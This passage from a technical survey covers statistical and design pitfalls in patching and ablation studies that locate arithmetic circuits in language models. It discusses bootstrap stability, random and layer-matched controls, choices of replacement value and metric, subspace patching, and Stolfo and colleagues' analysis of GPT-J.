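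The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). The low bootstrap figure is odd, because means from two fresh datasets should differ about as much as those from two bootstrap samples of the same size. Unless the fresh datasets were larger, the bootstrap may overstate how much a circuit would change on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

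Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. Of seven configurations run on Greater-Than in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so agreement with the model's answers did not single out one set of edges.

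One response is to discard unstable edges before building the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB and scored every entry on hidden test problems. A team led by Nikankin bootstrapped the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. Their full method, which also changed how they selected edges, did well on several tasks. It made little difference on arithmetic, where plain EAP-IG already had a nearly perfect score.

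### Random edges and layer-matched heads

A stable circuit could still be no better than a random one of the same size. MIB tests this by giving every edge a random score and building circuits from the highest-scoring edges. Mueller and colleagues average the results over three random seeds. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and summarise the curve of faithfulness against size in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher values are better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

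The arithmetic results are for Llama-3.1-8B and average over addition and subtraction with one- or two-digit operands. The other models in the benchmark either split numbers into digits or could not do the arithmetic.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attribution patching, individual neurons | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| EAP-IG, edges | 0.00 | 0.99 |

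The random CPR of 0.25 comes from how the benchmark calculates the area, so it does not show partial success. The largest incomplete circuit has half the edges, and the complete model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. If faithfulness is zero up to the halfway point, the area under the straight line from there to the complete model is 0.25. Random circuits therefore recovered almost nothing, even with half the edges. The neuron-level method barely improved on the random CPR when Mueller and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest positive scores. It did much better on CMD, for which they ranked neurons by absolute score.

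This baseline shows that not just any set of edges of the same size is enough for the task. It is easy to beat, because the model cannot do the task with only a random half of its edges. Edges that the model needs for every kind of text would beat it as easily as edges that add numbers.

Layer-matched controls are stricter because some layers may be more sensitive than others to any removal. Li and colleagues compared their chosen heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 heads, ablating the chosen sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5–91.6% of the effect of the symbol counts, while ablating the random sets removed 2–7%. They also tested eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts in a task with English sentences, where the model had to judge which of two claims had more reports in its favour. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy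 by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for layer-matched sets.

A control head from the same layer may still write a much smaller vector than the head under test, so Li and colleagues also drew controls from the four heads in that layer whose outputs were closest in size to the tested head's. This makes it less likely that the chosen heads stand out merely because their outputs are large.

The number of random sets limits what any of these comparisons can show. Even if the tested set does more damage than all $k$ random sets, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(k+1)$. The GSM8K experiment described earlier used three random heads, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.25.

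### Disturbances of the same size

Choosing other heads changes both what the researcher removes and where. Kousar and Zia (2026) kept the location fixed in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer, so their results are relevant to the method but not to arithmetic.

Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ adds the vector $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. As a control, Kousar and Zia instead added $\Delta$ with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same point, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They define the content effect as the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the shuffled one.

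In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, the largest drop for any block, with a p-value below $10^{-38}$. The shuffled disturbance, a meaningless change made in the same place, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Without this comparison, a standard analysis would have identified the block as the model's most important.

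The control did detect content in two attention-only image models. The real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled one in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point worse in Swin-T. One shuffle was not always enough to estimate the effect reliably. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

Shuffling can put a large value in a coordinate that is normally small, which may disrupt the network. This could matter in language models too. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled disturbance reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that keeps every value in its place and flips the signs of about half of them. In MambaVision, this control gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling.

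### Repeating the whole selection

These controls treat the tested components as given, but researchers usually find them through a long search, and each step can select components because of noise. Li and colleagues, for example, started with 384 heads, shortlisted 192 by direct attribution, cut these to 48 by intervening on single heads, and then added heads to a set one at a time.

To see what the search would find by chance, they repeated it 99 times with scrambled labels. Each pair consisted of a prompt with many copies of one symbol and a prompt with few. In each trial, they randomly chose whether to swap the two labels in each pair, then reran every step from the first shortlist to the final score. The real labels gave a score of 2.69 logits and a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials allow. Only one of the four orderings had enough distinct pairs for the test.

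The score cannot exceed the total effect of the symbol counts, and swapping labels at random reduces that effect to nearly zero. Any heads that carried a sizeable share of the real effect would therefore probably pass this test, so the layer-matched comparison is better evidence that these particular heads matter.

The same idea works for ablation scores in arithmetic. If a head has no effect and its errors are symmetric, flipping the sign of $d_i$ on a random half of the prompts does not change the distribution of its mean. A researcher can apply the same flips to all 1,024 heads, record the largest absolute mean, and repeat this a thousand times. In the example above, these maxima would average about 0.17 logits, so an observed top score of 0.16 would be unremarkable. Using the same flips for every head preserves any correlation between heads, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

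### Circuits that matter for every task

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal statistical tests for circuits. They tested whether a circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues point out that such tests start from a fixed circuit and don't show whether new prompts would have led to a different one.

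Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also require that a circuit recur across prompts and matter more for its own task than for others. They examined addition and five other tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

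| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost on a circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures are for EAP-IG. The last column compares the accuracy a task loses when Li and Subramani ablate its own circuit with the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task, whereas neuron circuits were specific but changed almost entirely from prompt to prompt. A second attribution method gave the same contrast. However, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks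 averaged 0.56.

Ablating the circuits for addition did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers. However, Li and Subramani drew the random sets from outside the circuit, which limits the comparison. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP layers, and the circuits for all six tasks share 14 of them. If a circuit contains more than those 14, too few remain for an equal control. Some random sets may therefore have had fewer MLP layers than the circuit, which would exaggerate the circuit's importance.

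Of the six tasks, only addition had components whose ablation mainly affected that task. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared for every prompt and excluded those that addition shared with another task. Ablating the components found only for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the equivalent components either reduced accuracy at least as much on other tasks or had little effect on any task.

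This is good evidence that some heads or MLP layers matter much more for addition than for the other tasks, but it does not establish that they perform the addition. The other tasks call for names, answer letters or truth values, so components that only read or write numbers could produce the same result. Subtraction, or copying a number from the prompt, would be a more demanding comparison.

### Certain effects and important effects

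With enough prompts, an effect can be statistically distinguishable from zero and still be too small to matter. Over the roughly 75,000 arithmetic prompts in MIB, a standard deviation of 0.5 logits gives a standard error of about 0.002 if the prompts are independent. A mean effect of 0.01 logits would then be more than five standard errors from zero, but it would raise the odds of the right answer by only about 1%.

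Kousar and Zia found statistically significant effects of little consequence in their image model. The real and shuffled ablations had significantly different effects on the log-probability of the correct class for 11 of 12 blocks, but in one case the difference was only 0.004. The two ablations had almost the same effect on the rank of the correct class, so the blocks had slightly changed the model's confidence but not its ranking of the classes.

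Conversely, a non-significant effect may be large. The head with a mean effect of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 has no significant effect, but its 95% interval reaches about 0.15. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and use an equivalence test to show that the data exclude anything larger. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.

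Suppose the researcher chooses a margin of ±0.1 logits, because very few of the problems have a smaller logit difference.

| Prompts | Mean effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | -0.048 to 0.148 | -0.032 to 0.132 | Undecided |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.102 to 0.298 | 0.118 to 0.282 | Real and larger than the margin |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.030 to 0.070 | 0.034 to 0.066 | Real but negligible |
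| 2,500 | 0.01 | -0.010 to 0.030 | -0.006 to 0.026 | Negligible, and possibly zero |

Kousar and Zia used such a test for the content effect averaged over all 12 blocks. They set a margin of 0.10 percentage points after a pilot study but before the main runs. The 90% interval ran from -0.044 to 0.016, so the average content effect was negligible by that standard.

The average can hide effects in individual blocks. One block in the same model had a content effect of 0.19 points, nearly twice the margin. In Swin-T, eight of the 12 blocks had significant content effects, but some were positive and others negative, and they averaged only 0.07. The margin must also suit the size of the damage. Total damage from the typical MambaVision block was only 0.34 points, so a content effect of 0.10 would have been almost a third of it. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided content effects by damage, and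 found about the same share in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

Averaging over prompts can hide effects in the same way. If a head's effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, removing the head still shifts many problems by half a logit or more, which may change some answers. Counting the changed answers tests for this directly. If no answers change across 100 independent problems, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If none change across 1,000, the upper limit falls to 0.3%.

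## How the design of an ablation changes the measured effect

Ablating a component means replacing it with something else, and different replacements can give the same component very different scores. The score also depends on where in the code the researcher makes the replacement and how they measure the damage. Running more prompts does not remove these differences, because they come from the design of the test rather than from sampling.

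### Four replacement values

On the prompt "226 - 68 =", a head in Llama3-8B that copies the second operand to the "=" position writes a vector that represents 68.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts |
| Resample | The head's output on a randomly drawn prompt, such as "21 + 17 =" |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage over a set of prompts |

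Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes only what varies. Like patching, it therefore gives a score of zero to a head that writes the same vector on every prompt.

Resampling removes the 68 and also supplies a wrong operand. If the vector for 17 replaces it, the model may compute 226 - 17 and answer 209. The logit of 158 then falls partly because the 68 is missing and partly because the 17 favours another answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing also includes the damage from values that fit no prompt. Such values give later layers a combination of vectors that never occurred in training, which can make their output erratic.

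A simple case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a component outputs a single number $f$, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts, and suppose the damage is the squared change in that number. Replacing it with a constant $a$ does an average damage of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-a)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (a-\mu)^2$$

Zero ablation therefore gives a score of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, and mean ablation gives $\sigma^2$. Resampling gives $2\sigma^2$, because the replacement varies as much as the original. If $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the three scores are 10, 1 and 2. The mean is the constant that does the least damage here, but in a real network, where later layers respond nonlinearly, another constant may do less.

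### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson define the optimal constant for component $c$ as

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(f^{c}(x) = a)),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of task prompts, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the ablated model's prediction moves away from it. They find $a^{*}$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

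No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than optimal ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^{*}$ is by definition the best constant. Resampling can't do better either, because its expected damage is an average over many constants, none of them better than $a^{*}$. All these methods delete the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

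They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, so the figures do not carry over directly to arithmetic. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

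| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, and mean ablation about three times as much. Resampling did roughly twice as much damage as mean ablation, as in the simple case above. The rank correlations matter more for localisation. Multiplying every score by nine would have kept the components in the same order, but zero ablation changed the order, and its rank correlation with the reference was only 0.59.

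Optimal ablation has limits too. Its loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions, so a head that hinders the right answer gets a positive score, just as a helpful head does. The constant also depends on the prompts. If every answer in the set lies between 150 and 180, a constant that favours that range will do little damage, so a component that finds the range will look unimportant.

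Corrupting the prompt can also introduce unfamiliar values. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making the corrupted run for activation patching. One replaces the operands with other numbers, and the other adds random noise to the operands' embeddings, the vectors that begin their residual streams. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the operands gave a peak at certain MLP layers up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

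Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from the name task in GPT-2 small. Certain heads copy the answer by attending to it, with an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads attended just as strongly to the other name. With noise, the heads split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to hide.

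### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

An informal experiment from 2026, on repeated words rather than arithmetic, gave opposite results under zero and mean ablation. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This type of network splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded when a word appeared for the second time. Zero-ablating head 3 in that layer lowered the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%.

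The experimenter attributed the effect of zero ablation to the zero vector, which never occurs in training, and dropped the claim that head 3 drives the feature. But head 3 could still drive it, because the average used for mean ablation came from prompts that all contained a repeated word. If head 3 writes much the same "this word is a repeat" vector on all of them, the average preserves that vector and the feature stays active. Averaging over prompts without repeats would distinguish the two explanations.

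The choice of replacement did not always matter. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% under both methods. These effect sizes come from one run on one layer of one model, and the experimenter did not try resampling.

The same problem with averages arises in arithmetic studies. Replacing an activation with its mean over subtraction prompts removes information about the operands but keeps any signal that the problem is a subtraction. Using a mean over all four operations removes much of that signal too.

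### Averages that keep one token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used this property of averages deliberately. They wanted to know how late Llama3-8B can begin to combine the numbers in a problem such as "42 + 20 - 15 =". Their context-aware mean ablation (CAMA) replaces the residual stream at position $t$, after the first $L$ layers, with

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[x_t^{(L)}(x')\big]$$

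CAMA averages over prompts that have the same token at position $t$. For the token 20, Mamidanna and colleagues kept the 20 and the operators in place, varied the operand before it, and averaged the resulting streams. The 15 makes no difference because it comes after the 20, and attention only uses the current and earlier positions. The average still contains the number 20 and its role as the second operand, but nothing about the 42. Because the operators never vary, CAMA tests when operand values move between positions, but not when information about the operators moves.

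The other tool, attention-based peeking, blocks attention between chosen positions by setting their attention scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Mamidanna and colleagues always left attention to the beginning-of-sequence token open, because blocking it ruined the model's performance.

Mamidanna and colleagues combined the two tools into a reduced model with three stages. In layers 0 to 14, CAMA hides the operands from one another. In layers 15 and 16, the last position can attend to every token. From layer 17 to layer 31, it can attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token. The other positions never receive any operand but their own. On problems of the form A + B + C, this model correctly answered 99.5% of the prompts that the intact model answers correctly, a measure they call faithfulness. Extending the first stage by one layer made performance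 collapse.

They then applied the same settings to other problems and to the later Llama-3.1-8B.

| Problem | Faithfulness, Llama3-8B | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A + B - C | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A - B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A - B - C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A - B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

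The low score on A - B + C may be weak evidence about the method, since the intact Llama3-8B solves only 29.6% of those problems. The high scores on three-operand problems are evidence against one natural account, in which the model works out A + B at an early position and adds C later. The reduced model cannot do this, yet it still gets the answer. The intact model may still do so, because a network can have two routes to the same result.

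Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also tested the intact Llama3-8B, cutting the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of problem, and doing it in layer 16 did so on all but two. This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues, who could recover the answer only at the "=" position and only from layer 16 onwards. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain why cutting attention in layer 13 also hurt problems beginning with A - B, even though the reduced model moves no operands in that layer and scores 0.995 on A - B - C.

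Few heads do the copying. Removing the 59 least important of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 left accuracy on A + B + C at 95.5% in the reduced model and 98.8% in the otherwise intact model. Three of the remaining five heads each attend mainly to one operand. Removing the head that attends to the second operand, after two others had already been removed, lowered the reduced model's accuracy from 64.5% to 8.5%.

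The choice of ablation decided whether Mamidanna and colleagues found any of this. They tried four other ways of keeping the operands apart in the early layers:

- copying each token's embedding straight to layer 15
- averaging over random tokens instead of arithmetic prompts
- letting each token attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token
- running each token through the early layers as a prompt of its own

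All four methods gave a faithfulness of zero. Given CAMA's result, the better explanation is that they also destroyed other information, such as the fact that a token is part of a sum. Without that result, any one of these scores would have suggested that the model needs to combine operands in the early layers. High faithfulness under an ablation shows that the model can work without what the ablation removed, but low faithfulness may only mean that the replacement disrupted the model in other ways.

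The reduced model handled "The sum of A and B is" perfectly, but its faithfulness was at most 0.02 on word problems about cookies and on short Python programs. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these prompts need extra components for understanding language or code. But CAMA keeps the wording of the prompt, so the model may instead be moving operand values earlier, or through other positions, when a number belongs to a person or a variable. In GPT-J and Pythia, two older models, even the best settings needed seven or eight layers of transfer and gave a faithfulness of only 0.65 and 0.62 on addition.

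### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An ablation can also fail because the code removes something other than the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing an existing implementation for GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of this model produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The layer places these side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which amounts to

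$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

where $W_h$ is the block of the matrix that belongs to head $h$. The output has 768 numbers, and every head contributes to all of them. Setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes head $h$. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the multiplication, which removed a small part of every head. The mistake is easy to make, because 768 divides neatly into 12 slices of 64 and the code runs without complaint.

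Huang scored all 144 heads both ways on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and their top fives had no heads in common. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, again with no shared heads. The faulty scores look like ordinary ablation scores, and testing on new prompts would not expose the error. Huang's code now checks before each run that the intervention zeroes the intended slice and leaves the rest of the layer's input to the matrix unchanged.

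### Floors and ceilings

Huang also ran GPT-2 small on 200 additions of two numbers from 1 to 20. It got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, so accuracy can fall there, but ablating a head may lower the model's confidence considerably without changing any answer.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases. It averaged -0.83 on copying and -7.44 on arithmetic. A fall of 0.1 means the probability of the correct answer has dropped by about 10%, whatever its starting value.

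The five heads with the largest effects were chosen on half of the 200 copying prompts and measured again on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. Sets of five random heads averaged 0.029, and sets matched by layer averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412, so chance selection is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.001).

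It is much less clear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random sets, with a p-value of 0.078. Huang then committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task. The selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056, and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001, so the result depends on the model.

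The first run implies that ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27. That effect is real, but it does not help locate arithmetic, because the model could not add. The heads may have made numbers, or any sensible continuation, more likely. A continuous metric can reveal an effect when accuracy is too low to show one, but it does not show that the model did a calculation. Huang also used only zero ablation and notes that some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar zero vector.

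### How the metric changes the ranking

Which component ranks first can depend on whether the effect is measured by probability, accuracy or logit difference. Suppose that on "226 - 68 =" the model has only four serious candidates: 158 with a logit of 10, the near miss 159 with 9, the word "the" with 6, and the contrast answer 38 with 4. The probability of 158 is 0.72. Removing each of three components has the following effects.

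| Effect of the removal | Fall in logit difference (158 against 38) | Fall in probability of 158 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers 158 by 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 159 |
| Raises 38 by 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 158 |
| Lowers all three numbers by 5 | 0 | 0.48 | "the" |

The second removal has the largest effect on the logit difference, although it hardly affects the model's behaviour. The third has the largest effect on probability, although the component may only promote numbers in general. The first and third have equal effects on accuracy, and the second has none. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise all the candidates together. In arithmetic, its weakness is that it compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. If a model is uncertain between 158 and 159, a removal can switch its answer from 158 to 159 with little change in the logit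 difference between 158 and 38, so it helps to report the difference from the strongest wrong answer as well.

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison was an early systematic test of these choices. In their first test, they missed a head that hinders the task when they measured effects by probability. They also tried a corruption that replaced all the names in the sentence, which lowered the right name's average probability to 0.0005. With this corruption, they missed both heads known to hinder the task when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

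The metric also changed where the effect appeared to be. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at each token of the subject. The last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have had far more reason to say that the model processes the fact at the last subject token.

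### Patching a single direction

Patching does not have to replace a component's whole output. A researcher who suspects that one direction in a layer carries, say, the second operand can patch that direction alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from prompt $x'$ into prompt $x$ gives

$$f_{\text{patched}} = f(x) + \big(v \cdot f(x') - v \cdot f(x)\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. It copies its input:

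$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit holds the input, but the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the effect expected from patching the true signal, although the third unit has not changed. The patch has added half the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to the second unit, which is otherwise zero.

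An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Earlier work had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP in the name task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search that layer for a direction that would make the model treat the two names as if they had swapped places.

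| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | -8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. Removing this part should not change the effect of a genuine direction, and it changed the effect of the residual-stream direction only a little. In related experiments, the researchers found an even stronger direction in an MLP layer with random weights, which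 cannot have learned anything about names.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group includes the developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have an ineffective part. Their example is the third hidden unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ineffective part (0, -0.4, 0.8) and an effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the effective part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true signal would count as an illusion by this test.

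The example works only if the effective part keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap. But the rescaled test does not prove Makelov and colleagues right, because the spurious direction also passes it. Because the network has a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and the effective parts of both candidates lie along that direction. The small network shows how a dormant pathway can produce an effect, but not whether the test for one is reliable.

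Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove half of a logit difference without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning when the original difference is small, but the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, so halving it is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone.

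The two groups disagree less about how the model works than about how to describe it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% with one in the MLP layer. They traced the information mainly to layer 8's attention heads, as earlier work had. Makelov and colleagues accept that calling one pathway real and another dormant depends on treating heads and MLP layers as separate units, since rotating the small network's hidden layer swaps the two directions.

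## Patching and ablation of arithmetic in pretrained language models

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find where pretrained language models do arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the analysis in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a question such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with six wordings for each of the four operations. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

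A layer's score comes from two questions with the same wording and operation but different operands, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 30. The layer's output at one token position on the first question replaces its output at that position on the second, and the score measures how far this moves the model from 44 towards 32. The experiment covered every MLP layer and attention block at every position, with 50 pairs of questions per wording and operation.

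### A score with two denominators

Let $r$ be the answer to the first question (32) and $r'$ the answer to the second (44). $P$ is the model's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability after. The indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')} - 1\right)\right]$$

$P(r)$ starts close to zero, and $P^*(r')$ falls close to zero whenever the patch suppresses the original answer, so a single pair can dominate an average. If a patch doubles $P(r)$ on 49 pairs, the first term is 1 for each. If it raises $P(r)$ from 0.000001 to 0.001 on the fiftieth, the term is 999 for that pair. The fiftieth pair then accounts for 95% of the average, although the model still gives 32 a probability of only 0.1%.

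If $P^*(r)/P(r)=e^a$ and $P(r')/P^*(r')=e^b$, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(e^a+e^b)-1$. The sum $a+b$ is the change in the logit difference between $r$ and $r'$, because the softmax denominators cancel. For small effects, the score is about half that change. For large effects, it grows exponentially. When $a=b$, a change of 2 logits gives a score of 1.7, and a change of 10 gives 147.

Stolfo and colleagues also tried a version based on log-probabilities. When the two answers differ, this version equals $a+b$, which is the logit-difference effect. It identified the same parts of GPT-J, so although the denominators exaggerate the height of the peaks, they did not create them.

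The large effects came from the first MLP layer at the operand tokens, from attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and from MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. To compare these places, Stolfo and colleagues defined the relative importance of a set of MLP layers as

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{set}} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m)+1)}{\sum_{m \in \text{all}} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m)+1)}$$

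where the bottom sum covers every MLP layer at every position. The table gives the share that belongs to the upper half of GPT-J's MLP layers at the last token.

| What differed between the two prompts | Share of late MLP layers at the last token |
|---|---|
| Operands and answer | 40.2% |
| Operation | 31.4% |
| Operands, with the same answer | 4.4% |
| Numbers in a retrieval question | 8.7% |
| Subject of a factual question | 4.2% |

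The third row is the most informative because it pairs problems that have different operands but the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18, which both make 32. Patching a layer that carries the operands should still disturb the run, but patching one that carries the answer should not. The late layers' share fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, and in the other three models it fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. The attention peak stayed at layer 13, as it should if attention brings in the operands.

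The fall is partly a product of the formula. When the answers are equal, a patch that multiplies the answer's probability by $e^a$ scores $\frac{1}{2}(e^a+e^{-a})-1$, which is about $a^2/2$ for small $a$. Squaring shrinks weak effects more than strong ones. If an early layer changed the log-probability by 1 and a late layer changed it by 0.3, the late layer would account for 23% of the total change but only 9% of the relative importance. The log-probability version uses the absolute change when the answers are equal, and Stolfo and colleagues drew the same conclusions from it. The contrast is therefore real, even if 4.4% is too low.

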